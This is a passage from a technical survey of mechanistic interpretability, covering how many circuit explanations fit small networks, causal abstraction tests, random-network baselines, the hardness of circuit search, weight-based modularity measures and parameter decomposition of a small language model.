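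The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to build it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and output 1 if both checks succeed. Another is to check for A without B and for B without A, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
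|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which arrangement is inside the machine. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, neither is identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity for a fixed behaviour.

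An engineer could find out which circuit a logic chip uses by opening the case and reading the wires. This is harder with a neural network because its activations are continuous numbers, several neurons may carry the same information, and the researcher has to decide which neurons to read and which values to count as a 1. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) already described competing explanations as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, and called the problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

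### Causal abstraction

Interventions can distinguish between circuits or algorithms that have the same input-output behavior. Causal abstraction formalizes this. Researchers write down an algorithm with named variables, map each variable to part of the network's state, and require that interventions on the two have matching effects. The usual intervention is an interchange, in which researchers run the algorithm on one input (the base) but set one variable to the value it takes on another input (the source). The same intervention on the network is called activation patching.

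Suppose a neuron carries "at least one". The base input is A = 1, B = 1, and the source input is A = 1, B = 0. The neuron has the value 1 on both, so patching leaves the output at 0. If the neuron carried "only A" instead, patching would change its value from 0 to 1, and the output would become 1. The two arrangements give the same output on all four inputs but different outputs under this interchange.

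Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of base and source pairs on which the patched network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (1/N²) Σ_{b,s} 1[ Alg(b, V ← V(s)) = Net(b, h_V ← h_V(s)) ]

*N* is the number of inputs, *b* is the base, *s* is the source, *V* is a variable of the algorithm, and h_V is the part of the network's state mapped onto *V*. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. XOR has four inputs, so it has 16 base-source pairs. If the IIA is 1 for every variable, the algorithm and the network give the same answer after every such interchange.

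A variable doesn't have to correspond to a set of whole neurons. Researchers can transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, patch some of the transformed numbers, and reverse the transformation. Most have used linear maps, which means they look for each variable in a subspace.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check the candidates exhaustively. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

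In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible sub-network in isolation and kept those that made no mistakes. They then searched each of these for every consistent way to label its neurons as logic gates. A labelling is consistent if translating a neuron's activation into 0 or 1 gives the same result as applying its assigned gate to the translated values of the neurons that feed into it.

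In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers propose an algorithm and then search the network for it. The team tried mapping the algorithm's variables onto every set of neurons and kept the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

One XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms, but both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. Neither search identified a unique location or a unique algorithm.

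Another XOR network they describe shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. One neuron in its first hidden layer has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a middling one when only one input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. A researcher who counts both middling and high activations as "on" will label the neuron "not both", while one who counts only high activations will label it "neither". A second neuron in that layer follows the same pattern, so the activations fit either assignment of the two labels.

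Some of the competing explanations barely differ, so the totals overstate the problem. Among the listed labellings of one circuit, some pairs differ only in what a gate would do if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which no input can cause. The circuit-first search on this network produced 114,230 explanations, whereas only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the interchange test, with 12 mappings in total. Two of those four formulas are the other two with some 0s and 1s swapped, and one of the remaining two only adds a redundant step to the other. Several mappings differ only because two neurons each pass the test for the same variable. Every mapping that passed assigned "not both" to the same neuron, so the test settled which neuron had which job.

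Causal tests can therefore remove much of the ambiguity, but many explanations still passed in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first totals are underestimates because the team skipped the densest circuits and ignored gates spread over several neurons.

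XOR is an easy test because a sub-network has to be right on only four distinct inputs. A more demanding task should leave fewer candidates, and this was partly true. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

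The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and enumerated the sub-networks of its last layers, which were at most three neurons wide. They found 3,209 valid sub-networks, any of which could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers. This suggests that larger networks may also have many valid circuits, but the enumerated part was tiny, and nobody can enumerate every sub-network of a language model.

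### When the map does the work

The algorithm-first strategy has a more serious problem if researchers allow any alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is then a perfectly fitting map between any algorithm and any network. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has an activation that can produce it.

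If every input produces a different activation, the activation contains all the information about the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variables even if the network doesn't. If each output also has an activation that produces it, the map can translate the patched variables into an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The network can therefore pass the test even when the map, rather than the network, implements the algorithm.

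Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes. The maps reached 100% IIA on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. An earlier study of small networks had found that the first layer was easier to match to the tested algorithms than later layers. That pattern disappeared with more powerful maps, so it depended on what the maps could express as well as on the network.

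The proof no longer works if researchers are restricted to linear maps. But this restriction assumes that networks encode their variables linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some concepts in other ways. Researchers who use only linear maps may therefore miss real variables, but if they allow any map, they may find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. One of their results suggests that comparing the two is still informative, because the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the models trained. A simple map that works on a trained network and fails on an untrained one is much better evidence than a perfect score alone.

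### Dead salmon and random networks

Neuroscientists learned the value of such a comparison in 2009, when a team showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The team had tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings from artificial networks. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, causal abstraction and other methods to obtain plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations of untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Because those networks did compute the gate, an explanation of how they did it need not be false. The result from Sutter and colleagues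 is more damaging, because they perfectly matched an untrained language model to a method for finding indirect objects, and the model had no such method.

The paper proposes comparing every finding with the same analysis of randomised copies of the network. If *B* copies supply the comparison, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. They trained probes on the activations of BERT, an early language model, and of 20 randomised copies of it to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes on BERT did far better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the copies at any layer. Probes for a word's part of speech did pass in the middle layers. With 20 copies, the smallest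 possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer can pass at the usual 5% level only by beating all of them. A failure is therefore weaker evidence against a finding than it may seem.

This comparison catches explanations that would fit almost anything. It cannot choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network and no random one, and the paper regards it as a low bar. Its larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model that researchers estimate from data. They would have to state in advance which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. An explanation *e* then has the expected error

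L(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D(q(C), S_e(q)) ]

where *q* is a question drawn from the chosen distribution μ, q(C) is the network's true answer, S_e(q) is the explanation's answer, and *D* measures the difference between them. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. They should also report how uncertain the estimate is, as a clinical trial does.

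The paper distinguishes two causes of ambiguity. Underspecification means that the data are too weak to choose between explanations, which mainly affects methods like probing. The remedy is to narrow the range of permitted explanations. Overdetermination means that the network itself contains several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour, as in a network with two identical sub-circuits, A and B. Preferring the smaller one doesn't help, because they are the same size. More targeted interventions, such as disabling A and B separately and then together, may help. Researchers would then conclude that the network has both pathways, a single explanation that neither circuit provides alone.

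### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuit searches on language models are unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that searching with different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. The network may be using different mechanisms for different examples, or the search may be selecting different parts of the same mechanism.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only the tokens. A sequence such as A B C D appears in the input, A B C appears again later, and the network has to continue with D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC, the search that removes edges one at a time, three times per condition on each of five Pythia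 models, which gave them 75 circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that have different edges but seem to do the same thing. They found circuits with different edges for different bands of token frequency, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But when they tested each circuit on the other bands, the edges that seemed specific to one band helped on all of them. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Swapping internal representations between bands also gave no sign of different computations. Even within one band, repeated searches returned different circuits that did the same thing.

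A test may find no difference because it is insensitive, so the researchers also tried their procedure on models with a known difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. The procedure detected the difference in both structure and function, which makes the negative result far more convincing. That result still applies only to connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, so features inside those components could be specialised.

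The result also depended on ablating individual edges. When the researchers instead kept every outgoing connection of any component the circuit used, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, and circuits seemed to work well for reasons unrelated to the edges ACDC had chosen.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. The table gives the normalised faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1.

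| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found separately for addition and entity binding do not work on each other's task, but searching on a mixture of the two tasks gave one circuit that is faithful to both. Of its edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms, and a researcher could not have detected this from the faithfulness score.

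Rai and colleagues then asked whether this happens within what researchers treat as a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in three models. They counted a circuit as transferring to another variant if it was about as faithful on that variant as the variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
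|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might partly overlap. Just seven pairs failed in both directions, and they are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

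Some of the failures may reflect gradual variation rather than separate mechanisms. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. In between, transfer and the overlap between circuits both declined gradually with distance. This resembles the contrasting deficits of the patients with blind spots at 9 and 15 degrees, which came from one continuous map. A researcher who had tested only the first and eighth positions might have concluded that the model used two separate mechanisms.

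Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples in a mixed dataset before searching for circuits. They describe each example by the attribution scores of its edges, cluster examples with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms and test whether the circuits differ in what they can do.

The two papers' evidence is compatible, even though they sound as if they disagree. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens appeared, while Rai and colleagues changed how the problem was posed. On sequence completion, where the tasks are nearly the same, the results are too, with all nine pairs transferring both ways. Both teams also rely on transfer instead of comparing diagrams, and Rai and colleagues' figures support that choice. The median overlap (where 1 means identical edges) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways,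 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Overlap therefore could not have distinguished pairs that transferred both ways from those that transferred only one way.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. It varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore cannot assume that every change of method produces only the harmless variation that Bayat Makou and colleagues found. Some choices, such as whether to use zero ablation or patching, change the question, and circuits found by asking different questions may well behave differently.

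*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends exhaustive testing to pre-trained language models by limiting the search to a small group of neurons that researchers might report as the cause of an answer. It tests every subset of that group on natural-language questions. The ambiguity found in toy networks also occurred in these models. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

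### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the practical view that it doesn't matter if several circuits pass the same tests, as long as the explanation works. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. If every candidate circuit supports the same predictions and interventions, choosing among them may also be a matter of convenience.

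Some variety in explanations is also unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on the level of abstraction, so the same circuit has different interpretations at different levels. At the most detailed level, a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Two descriptions at different levels can both be true. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as conflicting only when they posit different algorithms or locations under the same goal and standards.

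The engineer's reply holds only if the candidates also agree on untested cases, and they may not. The two ways of choosing a pronoun agreed on every sentence used in the search but gave opposite answers on others. Redundancy creates a different problem, because someone who wants to stop an unwanted behaviour has to know about both pathway A and pathway B.

Others would add criteria to rule out more explanations. Simplicity, the most obvious criterion, did not single out one explanation in the networks Méloux and colleagues studied, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. *Certified Circuits* proposes stability, meaning that small changes in the examples should not change the circuit. Li and Subramani propose consistency across inputs and specificity to the task, although neither their component circuits nor their neuron circuits met both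 criteria. Méloux and colleagues have more hope for the full form of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out.

### The cost of searching

Researchers looking for the smallest circuit can also seldom be sure they have found it. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, too many to check one by one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a multi-layer perceptron contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

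Adolfi and colleagues start their proof from a problem known to be hard, which is deciding whether a crowd contains *k* people who all know one another. They turn it into a circuit search by constructing a network with a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, and two more. The network contains a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the crowd contains such a group. For three people, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast way to find minimal circuits would therefore also solve the original problem quickly, and no fast way to do that is known.

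Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even if the circuit has to match the network on only one input, or if researchers look only for small circuits. Fast methods also cannot guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size.

These are worst-case results about minimal circuits. They do not prove that the networks people train are among the hard cases, and a researcher may be content with a circuit that is small but not minimal. But Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is hard even when the researcher can read and change everything in the network, which undermines the expectation that complete access makes the search easy. They suggest that workable methods will need extra knowledge about the structure of the problem, or restrictions on the architecture.

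## Modules found in the weights

A circuit search starts from a task, so the parts it finds depend on which tasks the researchers chose. Chater's allergy example showed how badly such a choice can mislead. Researchers can instead look for groups of strongly connected neurons first, then ask what each group does. If a network is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, its connections should be strong within groups and weak between them.

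### Scoring a division

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained networks into graphs. Each neuron is a node, and two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. For image networks they used channels as nodes, a channel being a set of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image. They scored each division of the graph by its normalised cut:

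n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X_i. The volume vol(X_i) adds up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs and two outputs, with these weights:

| | Output A | Output B |
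|---|---|---|
| Input A | 4 | 1 |
| Input B | 1 | 4 |

If the two A neurons form one group and the two B neurons form the other, each group has a volume of 10, because each neuron's edges add up to 5. Edges with a total strength of 2 leave each group, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Pairing input A with output B instead gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection strength that runs between groups, which is 20% for the better division and 80% for the worse one.

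Graph modularity, written *Q*, is a similar score that Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman developed for networks of all kinds:

Q = Σ_g (e_g − a_g²)

For each group *g*, e_g is the share of edge strength that lies inside the group, and a_g is the share of all edge ends, weighted by strength, that belong to its neurons. If the edges were rewired at random without changing each neuron's total strength, about a_g² of the strength would fall inside the group. In the example, each group contains 4 of the 10 units of edge strength and half of the edge ends, so Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. The maximum Q for two equal groups is 0.5.

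Neither score means much without a comparison, because any uneven set of weights will form clusters to some extent. The four weights in the table can be arranged in six ways. The best n-cut is 0.4 in two of these arrangements and about 1.1 in the other four, so a random arrangement has a one-in-three chance of looking as modular as the original. Filan and colleagues made the same comparison for real networks by shuffling the weights within each layer and clustering the shuffled copies.

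### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 clusters. Finding the best division is computationally hard, so they used a standard approximation called spectral clustering. They also pruned some of the networks, setting 90% of the weights to zero.

| Network and training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, plain | 10.02 | 10.17 |
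| Digit classifier, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| VGG photo classifier (CIFAR-10), plain | 8.19 | 3.82 |
| VGG photo classifier (CIFAR-10), dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier (ImageNet) | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| Inception-V3 photo classifier (ImageNet) | 2.91 | 2.94 |

All five plain digit classifiers were more clusterable than every one of their 50 shuffled copies, and all six ImageNet networks tested were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. But networks with plain training on CIFAR-10 were far less clusterable than their shuffled copies, and penalties on large weights had irregular effects. Clusterability is therefore common but depends heavily on how a network is trained.

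The differences are also small in absolute terms. Dividing by 12 gives the share of connection strength that crosses a border between clusters, which is about 84% in the plain digit classifier and 85% in its shuffled copies. With dropout and pruning, the share is 70% in the classifier and 77% in its shuffled copies. A far smaller share of the heat flow would cross between the well-insulated rooms in Simon's example. In Inception-V3 the share is only 24%, but it is almost the same in the shuffled copies, so nearly all of the network's separation comes from the architecture its engineers specified.

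The structure seems to come from learning. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When they used only 3,000 such images and no dropout, all ten networks memorised all the labels and became more clusterable than every shuffled copy.

The purpose of the clusters is less clear. Filan and colleagues guessed that clusters might come from parts of the network working independently, so they trained networks to add two digits shown side by side. Compared with shuffled versions of themselves, these networks were more clustered than networks trained on pairs of matching digits, where no addition was needed. They also trained networks on a dataset that mixed two unrelated kinds of image. If separate regions handled separate kinds of image, the mixture should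 have produced a lower n-cut than either kind alone, but its n-cut was between the two.

### What the clusters do

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether such clusters have functions of their own. They compared each cluster's neurons, one layer at a time, with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. They measured a set's importance by removing its neurons and recording the loss of accuracy.

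More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict. In VGG-16, clusters found from the weights were also more important on average than random sets. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the typical cluster was less important than a random set, though a few ranked very high.

The clusters did not correspond to the categories the networks were trained to recognise. If a cluster had dealt with dogs, for example, removing it should have hurt the recognition of dogs much more than that of other classes. In almost every condition, the effects of removing a cluster were no more class-specific than those of removing a random set of neurons, and in VGG-16 they were less so. For each cluster, Hod and colleagues then synthesised the image that most strongly excited all its neurons together. These images usually excited real clusters more than equivalent images excited random sets, which suggests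 that the neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. This is partly expected, since neurons with strong connections to the same inputs tend to respond to similar things.

Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study. It does not identify what a group does. All these networks were image classifiers, so the results are not direct evidence about language models.

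### Separate wiring without separate functions

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested how much separation a group of neurons needs before it specialises by building the separation into a network. They connected two densely wired sub-networks of 100 neurons and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each sub-network could do its part of the task by recognising its own digit and sending the other sub-network a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

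The researchers controlled *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the sub-networks that exist. With *N* neurons in each, there are 2N² connections inside the sub-networks and 2pN² between them. The share inside is 1/(1 + p), and half of all connections would fall inside by chance, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

*Q* is 0.41 with a tenth of the possible connections in place and 0.49 with a hundredth. Its maximum is 0.5.

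Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by freezing the trained network and retraining only a small readout from each sub-network, once to name its own digit and once to name the other. They divided the difference between the two accuracies by their sum, so a sub-network whose readout reached 90% on its own digit and 30% on the other would score 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. They also compared activity when one digit stayed the same and the other varied. By both measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the sub-networks in each direction. There was little or no specialisation at a *Q* of 0.35, which many network scientists would call highly modular.

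At that threshold, only about 1% of the connections run between the two groups. In Filan and colleagues' digit classifiers with dropout and pruning, about 70% of the connection strength ran between groups. Even when the researchers clustered the starting weights before pruning, the figure was about 48%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 1% is a count of connections between two groups, while the other two are sums of connection strength among twelve. Still, the gap is so large that nobody should infer specialised functions from clusters like these without testing for them.

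Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, extended the experiment with smaller sub-networks and more varied conditions. Specialisation was again weak even when *Q* was above 0.4. It was stronger when neurons and connections were scarce. For example, when both sub-networks saw both digits, they specialised mainly when each had too few neurons to recognise both digits on its own. Specialisation was weaker when the digits tended to match, because recognising one then gave information about the other.

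Specialisation also changed while the network was running. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the sub-networks began to communicate. *Q* cannot reflect this drop because it depends only on the wiring, which stays the same. A researcher who tested the same neurons before and after communication began could reach opposite conclusions about whether they form a module.

These are toy networks, and the task needs very little communication. Béna and Goodman suggest this might explain why so few connections are enough to mix the functions. A task that required more communication might have a different threshold. But the design should have favoured specialisation, since each sub-network had its own digit to recognise and needed to share almost nothing.

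### Grouping by causes or by effects

Another approach ignores the wiring and groups neurons that function alike. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) distinguish upstream similarity, in how neurons respond to inputs, from downstream similarity, in how they affect the output. For instance, an upstream measure would group two neurons that both respond to the loop at the top of a 9, but a downstream measure might not if one raises the score for "9" and the other lowers the score for "7".

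They trained 270 small digit classifiers and kept the 249 that worked reasonably well. Within each hidden layer, they measured the similarity of every pair of neurons with eight methods, four upstream and four downstream, and searched for the grouping with the highest *Q*. The upstream methods mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream methods, but the two families agreed little with each other. Untrained networks showed the same disagreement, and training slightly reduced it.

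Even with every activation and gradient available, the boundaries between modules depend on whether researchers define a neuron's function by its causes or its effects. Grouping neurons by their causes may help researchers learn what information a network holds, but it won't reliably predict which behaviour will suffer when they remove a group.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised *Q* more than any other change in training. They had expected it to lower *Q* by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, it made neurons within each group behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can stand in when training switches another off. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. Such redundancy raises the score but has little to do with a division of labour.

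### Weight masks

Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber used weight masks in 2021 to look for modules defined by their function. A mask keeps some of a network's weights and sets the rest to zero. Researchers freeze the trained weights and train only the mask, until the remaining weights perform a chosen subtask. If the masks for addition in two different contexts keep mostly the same weights, the network reuses one adder. If the masks barely overlap, it may have learned addition separately for each context.

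This tests whether a network reuses its parts, which *Q* and n-cut don't measure. A kitchen with separate pastry sections for lunch and dinner has specialised parts but doesn't reuse them. Béna and Goodman (2025) note that networks with specialised parts don't always recombine them to solve new problems.

With masks, researchers must again choose a subtask, and the search for a mask can itself create the module it is meant to find. Other researchers had already found masks that make networks with random weights perform well. When Béna and Goodman used masks as a third measure of specialisation in 2021, they therefore checked that masks worked much better on trained networks than on random ones. They kept 5% of the weights and counted how many of these lay in each sub-network. Specialisation rose more gradually by this measure than by the other two, but it was still slight until *Q* reached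 about 0.4. The check with random weights is essential because pruning, a very similar search, produced circuits for nonsense pronouns in the weight-sparse networks.

### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

Clustering assigns each neuron to one group, so it works poorly when neurons take part in several computations. Researchers have since turned to parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version in 2025, and that same year Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one that needs less compute.

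The tiny network from earlier shows what this means. Its weights can be written as

(4, 1; 1, 4) = 2.5 × (1, 1; 1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1; −1, 1)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The first piece adds the two inputs and raises both outputs equally. The second takes the difference between the inputs and pushes the outputs apart. When both inputs are 1, the second piece contributes nothing, so it could be deleted on that input without any effect. Yet no neuron and no single weight is idle.

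Another way to split the same matrix is by input, with one piece carrying everything from input A and another everything from input B. If the inputs are always equal or opposite, the sum-and-difference split needs only one piece at a time, while the split by input needs two. If the inputs arrive one at a time, the reverse is true. The weights alone therefore do not determine how to divide the matrix, and the method has to use the data as well.

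*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the two 2025 methods. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition makes each piece as large as the whole network. For each batch of examples, it keeps only the highest attribution scores, so few pieces are active on any one example. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses much smaller pieces, each a rank-one matrix, which reads a single direction from the incoming vector and writes a single direction to the outgoing one. It trains a function to predict which pieces matter. A related method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

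*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that did not line up with neurons, heads or layers, some that worked on features in superposition, and some that occupied several dimensions. Researchers had also found induction heads in a toy transformer and decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 small. The paper applies a new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to an entire small language model.

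### The objective

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where V_c is the direction that piece *c* reads, U_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. Training then repeats these steps:

1. A second network assigns every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each token.
2. The procedure multiplies each piece by a number between *g* and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from nothing to full.
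3. It runs the language model with these altered weights and measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, using KL divergence.
4. It adjusts the pieces and the importances to reduce the total loss.

The total is a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_random + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_Δ

L_random measures the damage when the numbers in step 2 are random, and L_adversarial measures the damage when an optimiser picks them to do the most harm. L_importance penalises using many pieces at once. L_frequency penalises pieces that are often important, with a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with frequency. It is meant to discourage pieces that combine several unrelated jobs. L_Δ keeps the remainder small. The adversarial and frequency terms are the main additions to the 2025 method.

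The adversarial term accounts for pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to an output. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that deletes all the unimportant pieces together might discard them both. Deleting either one alone shifts the output by 3, so both count as important under VPD. A commenter recommended this kind of test for the pruned circuits in weight-sparse networks.

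### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token, about 2% of those used.

Many pieces have recognisable roles. One in the second layer responds to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Each piece that forms queries and keys in that layer spans more than one attention head. A single pair of these pieces produces much of the attention to recent tokens, even though one head there looks like a typical Previous Token head. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this attention in every head that had shown a fair amount of it. The name "previous token head" is therefore misleading in this model,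 which raises doubts about whether whole heads were the right units in the indirect-object circuit.

The number of pieces also seems to depend less on the researchers' settings than a transcoder's feature count does. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is some of the best evidence so far that a decomposition can reflect the network's own structure, although the pieces themselves could still differ between runs.

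VPD and transcoders are closer on other measures. With the same number of active parts, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders when each method used its standard training objective, but not when the objectives matched. The researchers also tested whether each piece responds to one kind of thing by asking a language model to pick out the odd one among several texts. The language model did about as well with VPD pieces as with ordinary transcoder features, provided that the researchers ignored pieces of very low importance.

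The decomposed model also performs worse than the original. With only the important pieces switched on, its predictions were about as good as the original model's had been after 12% of its training. The adversarial term is meant to make the model robust, but it does so only to a limited extent. When an optimiser searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but their stated aim was that researchers could remove unimportant pieces in any combination, and the search found combinations that severely degrade the model's predictions.

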